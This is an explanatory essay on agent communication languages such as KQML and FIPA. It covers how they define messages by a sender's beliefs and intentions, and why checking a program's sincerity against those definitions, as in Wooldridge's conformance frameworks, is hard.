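# Verifying what software agents believe and intend when they communicate

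## What does it mean to specify a software agent by its beliefs and intentions?

A software agent is a program that acts with some independence on somebody's behalf. It keeps track of its surroundings, chooses what to do and often interacts with other agents. Agents built by different parties need a shared set of message types and shared rules for what each type means, which together are called an agent communication language. Several of these languages, including the standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), define a message by the mental state of its sender. For example, an agent that informs another must, among other things, believe what it says, and an agent that agrees to do something must intend to do it. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether anyone can check a program against such definitions, preferably before it is deployed.

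A buyer agent asks about a camera lens, and the seller agent for a web shop replies with a message of the type "inform" and the content "the lens is in stock". If message types are defined by mental states, the seller has used "inform" properly only if it believes that the lens is in stock. The seller breaks no rule if it believes this mistakenly, but it does break the rule if it believes the lens is gone and sends the message anyway, even if the lens is in fact in stock. Checking the stock therefore can't show whether the seller followed the rule, and anyone who wants to verify that needs an account of what it means for a program to believe something.

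### Why describe a program in mental terms

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, ascribing beliefs can be useful even to an engineer who has the source code, which already fixes what the program will do. His simplest example is a thermostat that can believe the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he chose the example partly to provoke.

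With larger programs, the reasons for ascribing beliefs become practical, even for someone who has the complete listing. A running program's state is usually hidden, and describing its beliefs may be the most convenient way to express what one does know about it. Simulating the program together with its environment may be a billion times too slow. Engineers often find a fault by first diagnosing a false belief and then looking for where the machine holds it. Ascribing beliefs may also allow general statements about a program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could yield, which is the most important item on McCarthy's list for verification. His later draft *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) gives an example similar to the web shop, in which a customer explains that the cash machine thinks the account is short because it doesn't yet know about this morning's deposit.

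McCarthy asked for a function that assigns to each state of the machine the sentences it believes in that state, and he proposed criteria for criticising any such function. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and should change in reasonable ways. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Fewer beliefs are better than more if they account for the same behaviour. The machine's assertions should also be among its beliefs, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. This last criterion is sensible for interpreting an unfamiliar machine, but it is a problem for testing sincerity. If we infer the seller's beliefs partly from its messages, we have partly assumed that the two agree, so a test of sincerity has to determine the beliefs in some other way.

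The philosopher Daniel Dennett used mental terms to predict behaviour. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, gives examples of two other ways to predict what a system will do. We take a physical stance towards the weather, which obeys the laws of physics, and a design stance towards a computer, which somebody built to fulfil certain functions. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's full description of this method. Dennett regarded the stance as a heuristic. It would work well enough for the buyer deciding whether to wait for a discount, but it doesn't identify which part of the seller program holds the belief about the lens, which a checker needs to know.

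### Belief as truth in every state considered possible

Logicians make belief precise with possible worlds. An agent usually can't tell exactly which state the world is in, so it considers several states possible. The agent believes p in a state if p holds in every state that it considers possible there. Formally, each agent i has an accessibility relation R_i, a set of pairs (w, u) such that in state w the agent considers u possible. Then Bel_i p is true at w exactly when p is true at every u with (w, u) in R_i. A model consists of the states, one relation per agent and a statement of which basic facts hold in each state.

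Three states are enough to model the shop. In state 2 below, a customer has bought the last lens over the counter, but nobody has updated the record.

| State | Lens on the shelf? | Seller's record | Seller considers possible | Buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | "in stock" | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | no | "in stock" | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | no | "out of stock" | 3 | 1, 3 |

Let p be "the lens is in stock", and suppose the actual state is 2. The seller considers only state 1 possible, and p holds there, so Bel_S p is true. The seller's belief is mistaken because p fails in state 2. The buyer considers states 1 and 3 possible. Since p holds in state 1 but fails in state 3, Bel_B p and Bel_B ¬p are both false, which means the buyer has no opinion about p.

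Nested beliefs are evaluated by applying the same rule twice. Take the claim that the seller believes the buyer does not believe p, written Bel_S ¬Bel_B p. From state 2, the seller considers only state 1 possible. From state 1, the buyer considers states 1 and 3 possible, and p is false in state 3, so ¬Bel_B p holds in state 1. The nested belief is therefore true in state 2. The buyer also believes that if the seller believes p, then p is true, because the lens is there in state 1 and the seller doesn't believe p in state 3. This belief is wrong in state 2, where the seller believes p but the lens is not there. If the seller now sends its message, the buyer will probably end up with a false belief, even though neither agent has been insincere.

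### Belief, knowledge and too much logic

The shape of the accessibility relation determines which general principles hold, whatever the facts about lenses. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) and *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence; Singh, Rao and Georgeff) both set out this correspondence. In the table, □ means either "the agent believes that" or "the agent knows that".

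| Principle | Formula | Condition on the relation | Belief (KD45) | Knowledge (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, closure | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | none | yes | yes |
| D, consistency | □p → ¬□¬p | serial: at least one state is possible from each state | yes | yes |
| 4, positive introspection | □p → □□p | transitive | yes | yes |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬□p → □¬□p | Euclidean: if u and v are both possible from w, then v is possible from u | yes | yes |
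| T, truth | □p → p | reflexive: each state is possible from itself | no | yes |

KD45 and S5 are the usual names of the two systems. (For belief, Singh and his co-authors print "symmetric" where the table has "transitive". This must be a slip, because a relation that is serial, symmetric and Euclidean is also reflexive, and then no agent could ever believe anything false.)

Only the last row separates knowledge from belief. To turn the seller's belief into knowledge, the relation must be reflexive, so in state 2 the seller must count state 2 among the possibilities. In S5 the relation is an equivalence, which sorts the states into groups where every state is possible from every other. States 1 and 2 then form one group. As a result, the seller does not know that the lens is in stock even in state 1, where the lens is on the shelf and the record is correct, because the record would look the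 same if it were out of date. A language that required a sender to know what it asserts would prevent this seller from making any claims about stock until the record was infallible. Requiring only belief would let the seller make such claims and allow for honest mistakes.

The introspection principles also assume more than they seem to. By principle 5, an agent that doesn't believe p believes that it doesn't, for every p that the language can express. Singh and colleagues call this a particularly strong assumption for limited agents. This seems right, since a stock program that has no beliefs about shipping law doesn't also believe that it has none. Principle D requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent, so if two of the seller's tables contradict each other and both count as its beliefs, no KD45 model describes the seller. McCarthy, who wasn't working in this logic, thought that we would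 sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people.

The best-known difficulty comes from the row that holds for every relation. If p is true in all the states that an agent considers possible, so is everything that follows logically from p. The agent therefore believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose the seller's database shows that one lens came in, that order 17 took one lens, and that nothing else came in. These entries imply that no lens is left, so in the logic a seller that believes the entries also believes that no lens is left, even if no routine has ever combined them. If the seller then informs the buyer that a lens is in stock, it counts as insincere in the logic, although an engineer would say that the program is missing a query.

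One can avoid this by giving the agent an explicit list of sentences and counting only those as beliefs. According to Singh and colleagues, few people adopted such representations because they don't naturally support inferences among belief, intention and the other concepts. Some hybrids keep the possible worlds but restrict them with a representation. Most of the field kept plain possible worlds and accepted that the agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs.

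### Intention as a goal that persists

The message type "inform" can be defined in terms of belief, but "agree" and "request" need intention. Logics of intention start from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it controls conduct, resists reconsideration and shapes later planning. Somebody who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow makes plans, cancels other plans and doesn't reconsider the decision every hour. Bratman gave no formal semantics for intention. Around 1990, two pairs of researchers each supplied one, and the resulting logics are called BDI logics, for belief, desire and intention.

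Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built intention out of belief, preference, time and action. (This is a surprising move, as Meyer and colleagues remark, since Bratman had insisted that nobody could reduce intention to other attitudes.) Time in their models is a single line of successive states. Preference has an accessibility relation of its own, and the preferred states always lie among those that the agent considers possible. Let φ be "the lens is with the courier", and write F for "eventually" and G for "from now on, always". In the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, the construction takes three steps:

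1. The seller has an *achievement goal* that φ if it prefers that φ will eventually be true and believes that φ is false now: Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ.
2. It has a *persistent goal* that φ if it has this achievement goal and will keep it until it either believes φ or believes that φ will never be true.
3. It *intends* φ if it has the persistent goal and also believes that at some point an action of its own will bring φ about.

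The original definition of a persistent goal also lets an agent drop the goal for some further reason, which it does not specify. For example, a student without a key plans to climb the dormitory wall, but somebody else opens the door. The student rightly drops the plan, though it has neither succeeded nor become impossible.

Under step 2, whether the seller has a persistent goal at noon depends on whether it keeps the goal later. Two sellers could therefore have identical memory contents at noon but different intentions, because one of them abandons the order at three o'clock for no reason. Verifying an intention requires the program's run (its complete sequence of states) or an argument about all possible runs, because a snapshot cannot show whether the program will keep its goal.

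Some of the criticism concerned communication. David Sadek and Philippe Bretier pointed out that step 3 is too strong for cooperation, because a buyer that wants the lens posted can't post it and can only get the seller to do so. They therefore required only that the agent prefer that some act of its own eventually be followed by the result, which explains why it would send a request. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin worried about goals that an agent can never drop. A seller might send a notice over a channel without acknowledgements and believe it will never find out whether the notice arrived. On the original definition, it can still have the goal that the notice arrives, but it will never be able to tell that the goal has been achieved. They proposed redefining the goal as coming to believe that the notice has arrived. Singh and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that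 persistence is enough for success in Cohen and Levesque's theory, although an agent can persist in trying to do something it has no idea how to do.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude instead of defining it in terms of others. Their logic has separate operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND, each with its own accessibility relation. A possible world in their models is a tree of time, in which each moment has one past and may have many futures, and each relation links a world at a given moment to other worlds. INTEND φ is true at a moment if φ holds at that moment in every world that the intention relation reaches. Within a single tree, "optional" means on at least one future path and "inevitable" means on all of them. The logic can therefore distinguish what the seller could do from what will happen regardless, which a single line of time can't express. Singh and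 colleagues, using a similar logic, show how much an agent's attitudes can differ with the example of somebody who wants to win the lottery, intends to buy a ticket and does not believe that the ticket will win.

How the three attitudes relate is then a matter of choice, and each choice adds an axiom that restricts the models. One of Rao and Georgeff's candidates is that an agent with the goal of having some option open believes that the option exists. Another is that no agent intends the same thing forever. A third is that an agent does whatever simple action it intends, which Meyer and colleagues find too strict because postponing may be reasonable. This freedom is useful to a designer but a problem for a standard, because "the sender intends to act" is ambiguous until the axioms are specified.

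### Side effects

The seller has one lens left and intends to dispatch it. It believes that dispatching it will leave the shelf empty. Does it intend the shelf to be empty? It had better not. Intentions drive further planning, so a seller that intended an empty shelf would have to do something about it if a new delivery arrived in the meantime, such as sending the delivery back. An ordinary seller would be pleased with the delivery and dispatch the lens as before. (The literature usually makes the point with a patient who intends to go to the dentist, expects pain and does not intend the pain.)

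In Cohen and Levesque's logic, "intends φ" and "believes that φ implies ψ" do not together entail "intends ψ". An agent can still end up intending a side effect it foresees, because the states it prefers all lie among those it considers possible. Suppose a seller intends to dispatch a parcel and believes that dispatch will always leave the shelf empty. The shelf then ends up empty in every future the seller prefers, so under the logic's definitions the seller prefers an empty shelf. If it holds the belief until the parcel leaves, it also intends the empty shelf. If it instead learns of a delivery and drops the belief before then, the preference lapses too early to count as a persistent goal, and so as an intention. Su and colleagues, whose work Meyer and colleagues report, later blocked the inference with a different semantics for preference, but had to give up a principle most people would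 like to keep, that whoever prefers "φ and ψ" prefers φ.

Rao and Georgeff's separate relations for belief and intention handle this case better. A world compatible with the seller's intentions need not be compatible with its beliefs. The intention worlds can therefore include one in which the lens goes out and the shelf is still full, which makes "intends an empty shelf" false. Omniscience remains a problem, however, because an agent that intends φ still intends every ψ that follows from φ by logic alone.

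### Four ways to check a claim about an agent

Someone might want to verify that Bel_S p is true in every reachable state where the seller is sending "the lens is in stock".

The most ambitious method is proof. One describes the program in a logic and derives the claim from it by rules of inference. A proof can cover infinitely many states and stock lists of any length, but finding it usually takes skill and often much human labour. Model checking searches exhaustively through the states instead of looking for a derivation. Evaluating the shop's three states above was a small model check done by hand. A program does the same for millions of states, and when the claim fails it can usually produce the offending run, which shows the engineer where to look. The usual difficulty is the number of states, since twenty independent yes-or-no variables already allow more than a million combinations.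 The checker may explore a model that somebody drew up by hand, in which case the result is only as reliable as that model, or it may explore the program code itself, which is called program model checking.

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. One bad run refutes the claim, but a thousand good runs don't prove it, as in McCarthy's remark about general statements and finite numbers of simulations. Run-time monitoring checks the program while it is in use and raises an alarm when the claim fails. It needs no model of the environment and catches every failure it can observe. But the alarm comes too late to stop the message that triggered it, and the buyer may already have paid.

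All of these methods assume that someone can determine whether Bel_S p is true in a given state of the program. This was easy in the three-state model, because a column of the table listed what the seller considers possible. A real seller program has no such column, only a variable, perhaps called "stock", with the value 1, and an instruction to send the message whenever the value is above zero.

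In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues write that, in computational terms, a belief may be the value of a variable, a relational database or an expression in a logic, and an intention may be a set of executing threads. They add that the semantics of the belief component should still conform to the logics of belief, but they give designers no method for showing that a given program meets this requirement. The paper also lists as an open question what computational model could underpin BDI systems in the way that a well-understood inference procedure underpins logic programming.

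Whether the same program counts as sincere can depend on how we link its variables to beliefs. Suppose we say that the seller believes the lens is in stock whenever "stock" is above zero. Then its one instruction guarantees sincerity in both state 1 and state 2. Suppose instead that the seller considers possible every state of the shop in which its own variables would have their present values. A value of 1 fits both states, so the seller never believes that the lens is in stock, and every "in stock" message it sends violates sincerity. Both definitions satisfy the KD45 axioms of belief, so those axioms cannot settle which one to use. Research on computational grounding looks for a principled way to choose.

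## What do KQML and FIPA messages require of the sender's mind?

In agent communication languages, the idea of tying a message to a state of mind comes from the philosophy of language. In the 1950s J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances, which he called performatives, do things instead of describing them. For example, a person makes a promise by saying "I promise to come". John Searle later worked out conditions for such acts, including a sincerity condition for each type. A speaker who asserts something should believe it, one who promises something should intend to do it, and one who requests something should want it. Searle held that an insincere promise is still a promise, though a defective one.

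Cohen and Perrault's *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979) treated speech acts as operators in a planning system, so that a program could plan speech and physical actions together. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the act, and effects, which the act should bring about. Suppose a seller wants a buyer to believe that a lens is in stock. The planner searches for an operator with that effect and finds "inform". If "inform" has the precondition that the speaker believes the content, a seller that doesn't yet know must first add a step to its plan, such as looking at the shelf. Early work in this line covered only requesting and informing, because beliefs and goals seemed enough to define them. It left out obligations, and the standards of the 1990s inherited both choices.

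### KQML and the form of a message

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a US research programme that began around 1990. Its members wanted expert systems, databases and other programs to exchange what they knew. Labrou and Finin recount in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that the members treated every program as a virtual knowledge base, whatever it looked like inside. They also separated the content of a message from the sender's attitude to it. The performative expresses the attitude, and the content can be in any language. KQML software ignores the content except to find out where it ends.

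The FIPA standard, which came later, uses the same syntax with different names for the message types. In FIPA's version, the seller's message about the lens could look like this:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name seller)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :in-reply-to lens-query-7
  :content "((in-stock lens42))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology camera-shop)
```

The first word is the performative. "In-reply-to" links the message to the buyer's question, "language" specifies the content's notation, and "ontology" identifies the vocabulary that defines "in-stock". The formal semantics covers only the performative, the sender, the receiver and the content. A program can therefore handle every line of this message correctly without meeting any of the mental conditions. According to Labrou and Finin, "using KQML" had in practice come to mean parsing messages and queueing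 them for delivery.

For its first few years, KQML had only informal definitions of its performatives. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, listed some questions this left open. If an agent denies an earlier "tell", does the denial mean that the agent never sent the message, or that it no longer believes the content? If one agent asks another to delete a sentence from its knowledge base, should the other now believe the opposite or have no opinion? KQML also had no performatives for promising or for agreeing to a request. The critics worked for France Télécom and were submitting their own language, Arcol, but their objections seem fair.

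### Inform, symbol by symbol

Arcol was the communication language of Artimis, a dialogue system that France Télécom demonstrated on a telephone directory of voice services. Artimis chose what to say by logical inference, so it needed exact preconditions for each speech act. FIPA adopted much of Arcol's semantics. In the standard, FIPA (2002) defines inform as follows:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
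  RE: B_j φ
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | the sender and the receiver |
| φ | the proposition in the content |
| FP | feasibility precondition: what must hold for i to send the message properly |
| RE | rational effect: the result for which i would choose this act |
| B_i φ | i believes φ, in the KD45 logic of belief |
| Bif_j φ | j has a belief on whether φ, so B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ |
| U_j φ | j is unsure about φ but thinks it more likely than ¬φ |
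| Uif_j φ | j leans one way or the other, so U_j φ ∨ U_j ¬φ |

The first half of the precondition, the sincerity condition, is that the sender believes φ. The second half is that the sender must not believe that the receiver already has a belief, or an uncertain opinion, on whether φ. The rational effect is that the receiver believes φ, but the receiver isn't bound to believe it. For Labrou and Finin, conformance means that the precondition holds whenever an agent sends the message, whether or not the effect follows.

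In state 2 of the three-state shop model, the last lens has gone but the record still lists it. The seller believes that the lens is in stock and that the buyer has no belief either way. If the buyer also considers neither possibility more likely, the seller may properly inform the buyer that the lens is in stock, although this is false. In state 3 the record is correct, and the same message would be improper because the seller believes that the lens is out of stock.

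This is what FIPA calls implicit belief, under which an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs (logical omniscience). A seller therefore violates the standard by sending the message above if its database entries together show that no lens is left, even if it has never combined them.

In the second half, ¬B_i(...) requires only that the sender lack a certain belief, whereas B_i ¬(...) would require it to believe that the receiver has no opinion. A seller that has never dealt with this buyer meets the first condition but not the second. Sadek and colleagues used both forms. Their opening list of Arcol's acts requires the sender to believe that the receiver does not believe the content, while their detailed account requires only that the sender not believe that the receiver already believes it. FIPA kept the weaker form and explains that a sender need not find out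 what the receiver knows.

The second half of inform's precondition separates inform from two related Arcol acts that FIPA also kept. An agent uses "confirm" when it believes the receiver leans towards φ, and "disconfirm" when it believes the receiver leans towards or believes something false. Sadek and colleagues adjusted inform so that the preconditions of the three acts never hold together, and a planner with a given aim never has to choose between two of them. This is convenient for Artimis, but it doesn't help a buyer worried about honesty, because the sincerity condition already covers that.

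Sometimes, also, none of the three acts allows an honest seller to pass on what it believes. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer has looked at an old stock page, and so has some belief about the lens, but doesn't know which version of the page it was. The seller can't inform, because it believes that the buyer already has a belief on the matter. It can't confirm, because it doesn't believe that the buyer is leaning towards φ, and it can't disconfirm the opposite, because it doesn't believe that the buyer holds or leans towards the opposite.

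FIPA calls this definition the operational version and also gives a "complete theoretical version", which has infinitely many conditions on nested beliefs. For example, the sender must not believe that the receiver believes that the sender does not believe φ, and the same pattern continues to every greater depth. FIPA chose the operational version, which a programmer might be able to implement.

When the buyer receives the message, it may conclude that the seller believes the lens is in stock and wants the buyer to believe it too. According to FIPA's prose, whether the buyer then believes the lens is in stock depends on how far it trusts the seller's sincerity and reliability. The accompanying formula is stronger, because it requires every agent to believe that whoever performs an act satisfies any of the act's preconditions that still hold afterward. In a model that obeys the formula, a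 buyer that has seen the message can't suspect the seller of lying. In a footnote on "confirm", FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but says the standard doesn't cover those cases.

### Request and the missing intention

The formal annex of the standard defines the other basic act, request, where a is an action:

```
<i, REQUEST(j, a)>
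  FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ B_i ¬PG_j Done(a)
  RE: Done(a)
```

When a buyer asks the seller to dispatch a lens, Done(a) means the dispatch has just taken place, and B_i Agent(j, a) means the buyer believes the seller is the only one who performs this action. PG_j is a persistent goal of the seller, much like Cohen and Levesque's, so the last condition requires the buyer to believe that the seller doesn't already have the dispatch as a persistent goal.

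The first term, FP(a)[i\j], covers the action's preconditions that concern the requester's mind. Dispatching a lens presumably has none, but the term matters when the requested action is itself a message. A question such as "is the lens in stock?" is a request that the seller inform the buyer whether it is. For this act, "query-if", FIPA derives the condition that the buyer neither believes an answer nor leans towards one. A buyer that already knows the answer and asks only to test the seller's honesty violates this condition.

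The main text of the same document has a different last condition for request, ¬B_i I_j Done(a), which means that the requester must not believe that the other agent already intends the action. A new customer with no idea of the seller's goals meets this condition but fails the one in the annex, which requires the customer to believe that the seller has no such goal. It is hard to see how a new customer would form that belief before asking.

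Neither version of the precondition requires the buyer to *want* the lens dispatched, which was Searle's sincerity condition for requests. In Arcol's opening list, the sender of a request does intend that the receiver act, and the sender of an inform intends that the receiver come to believe the content. The FIPA standard includes this intention through a general principle in its annex that an agent intending to perform a communicative act also intends its rational effect. Anyone who checks only the preconditions, as Labrou and Finin's account of conformance suggests, would accept a request from an agent that hopes for a refusal.

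### Most other acts reduce to these

FIPA's library has 22 communicative acts. Only inform, request, confirm and disconfirm are primitive, and FIPA defines nearly all the others from them. The table gives some of these definitions in words.

| Act | Basic act | What the sender conveys or asks |
|---|---|---|
| agree | inform | I intend to do the action, under this condition |
| accept-proposal | inform | I intend that you do the action, under this condition |
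| propose | inform | if you intend that I do the action, I intend it too |
| failure | inform | I intended a feasible action and tried it, but it isn't done and I no longer intend it |
| cancel | disconfirm | it is false that I intend you to do the action |
| refuse | disconfirm, then inform | I can't do the action; I haven't done it and don't intend to |
| query-if | request | inform me whether this is true |

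Suppose the seller agrees to dispatch the lens once the buyer has paid. Let α be the formula I_i Done(<i, dispatch>, paid), which means "the seller intends to have dispatched the lens, with payment made just before". Then *agree* is *inform* with the content α, and its precondition is B_i α ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j α ∨ Uif_j α). The sincerity condition, B_i α, requires the seller to believe that it has this intention.

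Unlike a person, an agent in FIPA's logic can't be wrong about what it intends, because FIPA has as a basic principle that an agent has a mental attitude exactly when it believes that it has it. B_i α and α are therefore equivalent, and the agreement is sincere if and only if the seller intends to dispatch. The definition of "cancel" relies on this equivalence, since it requires only that the sender lack the intention, whereas disconfirm would strictly require the sender to believe that it lacks the intention.

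An actual shop program might store the belief and the intention in different places. The order table could have a row marked "agreed" while the job queue, which controls the van, has lost the dispatch. If the row is the belief and the queue is the intention, the program violates the principle before it sends anything. FIPA too defines intention as a persistent goal, which makes this even harder. Under such a definition, a seller that agrees and later drops the order for no reason never had the intention, so its agreement was insincere from the start.

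The condition attached to an agreement causes a smaller problem, which also came up in the discussion of side effects. The formula α makes payment part of what the seller intends, but a seller may be willing to dispatch after payment without aiming to be paid. FIPA noticed a similar problem in accept-proposal, where a bidder may offer a price as a condition but be prepared to take another, and so doesn't firmly intend the first. The standard leaves this for a future extension.

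### Labrou and Finin's semantics for KQML

KQML eventually got a semantics of its own, which Labrou and Finin worked out over several papers from 1994 on. Each performative has preconditions for both sender and receiver, postconditions for both, and a completion condition, which describes the state once the conversation has achieved its purpose. The postconditions hold unless the receiver answers with "error" or "sorry". For "tell", from agent A to agent B with content X, the conditions come to this:

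| | Sender A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | believes X; knows that B wants to know whether to believe X | intends to find out |
| After | knows that B knows that A believes X | knows that A believes X |

The completion condition is the same as B's postcondition. "Tell" therefore succeeds when the receiver knows what the sender believes, whereas the goal of FIPA's inform is for the receiver to believe the content itself. Labrou and Finin suggest approximating "tell" in FIPA's language by informing the receiver that the sender believes φ. They don't think an exact translation is possible in general.

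KQML's "tell" also requires the sender to know that the receiver wants the information, whereas the sender of a FIPA "inform" may be ignorant of the receiver's mind. A seller therefore can't use "tell" to announce a sale to a passing buyer. To allow this, Labrou and Finin proposed an additional performative, "proactive-tell", whose only precondition is that the sender believes X.

The meaning of "believes" in these definitions is less clear. Labrou and Finin restrict how their terms for belief, knowledge, wanting and intention may combine, but they give no semantic model for these terms. The FIPA standard at least specifies KD45 for belief. Labrou and Finin's earlier paper, *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (1997), describes their mental vocabulary as only a way of viewing the agent, which is close to Dennett's position. This makes KQML easier to adopt, since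 no program has to contain anything called a belief. It also means two engineers could view the same program differently and disagree about whether it had used "tell" properly.

### Closing a deal at $5

Critics of Arcol describe two agents who have haggled over a price and reached $5. To conclude the negotiation formally, one of them repeats, "Okay, so the price is $5," believing that the other already agrees. Arcol's opening list forbids this message because it requires the sender to believe that the receiver does *not* believe the content. But people often close deals this way, and for good reason.

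The FIPA standard softened some of Arcol's conditions, but the change doesn't help here. FIPA dropped the requirement that the sender have a view of the receiver's ignorance, which helps a sender that doesn't know what the receiver believes. This sender, however, believes that the other agent believes the price is $5. It therefore believes that the other agent has a belief on the matter, so the second half of the precondition fails.

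Few other acts would let the sender repeat the price. "Confirm" requires it to believe that the receiver is still unsure, and "disconfirm" requires it to believe that the receiver is mistaken or leaning the wrong way. "Accept-proposal" reduces to "inform", so it is proper only if the sender doesn't already believe that the other agent has a view about its intention to accept. That condition fails here because both sides have already settled everything. A request to record the sale at $5 might be allowed, but it would be a different message. KQML's ordinary "tell" fails unless the receiver still wants the information. Only "proactive-tell" lets the sender repeat the price without further conditions.

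FIPA divides preconditions into ability preconditions, such as believing what one asserts, and context-relevance preconditions, which concern whether the act has any point in the situation. The standard doesn't limit conformance to the first kind, but if it did, the closing message would be sincere and merely redundant, which seems harmless. Planners like Artimis would be worse off, though, because they would again have several acts to choose from. This repair would also leave part of the oddity unexplained, because the closing message is meant to make the deal official rather than to change what anybody believes about the price. Making the deal official changes what the parties owe each other, and the approach based on public commitments starts from changes of that kind.

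### Which part of the standard is binding?

In standards documents, "normative" text is binding and "informative" text only explains. The main text of FIPA's document calls the definitions of communicative acts normative, so an agent that implements an act must follow its semantic definition. But the formal basis of those definitions is in "Informative Annex A". The annex describes itself as normative, since agents that claim to conform must behave as it defines, but also says readers may treat it as informative because it contains nothing new. The experimental version, FIPA (2001), already had the same normative clause and annex title, so the inconsistency wasn't introduced by a late editing mistake.

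The annex seems to add to the main text, despite the claim that it contains nothing new. The main text uses B, U, I and Bif in its formulas, but the annex explains them, specifies KD45 and states the principle about an agent's own attitudes. The binding formulas have no definite meaning without the annex, but counting it as binding gives request two binding definitions, and the new customer in the earlier example satisfies only one of them. Even the annex doesn't give the full definition of intention and refers the reader to a 1992 paper by Sadek.

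In *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, Pitt and Mamdani (1999) argued that mental attitudes have fundamental limitations as a basis for the language's semantics, and defined it through protocols instead. They still used mental attitudes to connect what an agent thinks about a message's content with what it does in response. They expressed this connection in separate normative and informative specifications and demonstrated it with two BDI-style agents. A protocol could easily include a closing message at $5. But if only the protocol is binding, a seller that follows it while asserting something it believes is false has broken no rule, and the buyer loses the guarantee that made a mentalistic "inform" attractive. In *Constitutive Rules for Agent Communication Languages*, Pitt (2003) returned to Searle for an alternative to intentional states, using his idea that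 speaking a language means following conventional rules.

FIPA continued to define messages by mental states but did not specify how a program should implement those states. Its annex allows a goal or intention to be an explicit term in a BDI agent, or implicit in the call stack and programming assumptions of a simple Java program. The annex gives no procedure for finding an intention in a call stack, and FIPA acknowledges there that it had not solved conformance testing.

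## Why can an outside observer not check whether a sender meets these requirements?

FIPA stated conditions for sending each message but gave no test of whether a program meets them. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Michael Wooldridge (1998) asked what a language would need for an independent observer to check this. He noted that the semantics of these languages mostly constrain the sender. If "inform" requires its sender to believe the content, that requirement is an ordinary software specification, which the sender, a program, either satisfies or doesn't.

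Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restates the resulting conformance problem as deciding whether a given program respects the semantics of a communication language whenever it communicates in that language. This is demanding because it covers every message the program could send. A seller that sends a million sincere messages does not conform if some rare combination of circumstances could lead it to send an insincere one. A program that never sends anything does conform. Wooldridge remarks that checking the syntax of the messages is trivial by comparison.

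### What the observer has to work with

The 1998 paper puts everything relevant to the problem into what it calls an agent communication framework. A framework for n agents has 2n + 4 parts, so the one for the shop, with its seller and buyer, has eight.

| Part | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| π_1, ..., π_n | one program for each agent | the seller's code and the buyer's code |
| L_1, ..., L_n | for each program, the set of its possible local states | every combination of values for the seller's variables and its place in the code, and the same for the buyer |
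| L_C | the communication language | messages such as "inform the buyer that the lens is in stock" |
| L_S | the semantic language, which expresses the conditions on senders | a logic with a belief operator |
| ⟦...⟧_C | a function from messages to formulas of L_S | takes the message above to "the seller believes that the lens is in stock", plus the clause about the buyer |
| ⟦...⟧_S | an interpretation of L_S, which determines the models in which each formula is true | the possible-worlds rule for belief |

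The programs are on this list. Wooldridge's observer is independent of the designer but can read the source code, which the buyer cannot do.

To use the framework, the observer must also describe the program in the semantic language. Write T(π_i, l) for a formula of L_S that says what is true of program π_i when it is in local state l. If the program sends message m in that state, it respects the semantics when

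```
T(π_i, l) ⊨ ⟦m⟧_C
```

To establish that a program conforms, the observer has to show that, for every state in which the program could send a message, every model that fits the program's description also makes the sender's condition true. A framework is verifiable if conformance is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the correct answer.

### Two frameworks that pass

Wooldridge gave two examples of verifiable frameworks. The simpler one uses ordinary propositional logic as its semantic language, with no operators for belief or other mental states. The requirement on the sender is then only that the message's content follows from the description of the sender's state.

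For example, a seller's database might record that one lens came in (r) and that order 17 took it (s), and its code might include the rule that if both are true, then it is false that a lens is in stock (p). The description of the seller is then r ∧ s ∧ (r ∧ s → ¬p). Of the eight ways to make r, s and p true or false, only one fits this description, and p is false in it. The seller may therefore send "no lens is in stock" but not "a lens is in stock". Anyone can check this with a truth table, so the framework is verifiable.

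The table doubles in length with every new variable, so with a hundred variables, a machine that tried a billion rows per second would need about 40 trillion years. According to an online summary of Wooldridge's paper, the verification problem is co-NP-complete for both examples. "Co-NP" means that whenever the answer is no, there is short evidence that anyone can check quickly. Here the evidence is a single row of the table that fits the description of the seller but makes the message's content false. When the answer is yes, there may be no such evidence. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in this class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

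The claim is easy to confirm for the propositional framework, because deciding whether one propositional formula follows from another is a well-known co-NP-complete problem. That classification describes the worst case, and current solvers can often handle thousands of variables when the formulas have structure the solvers can exploit.

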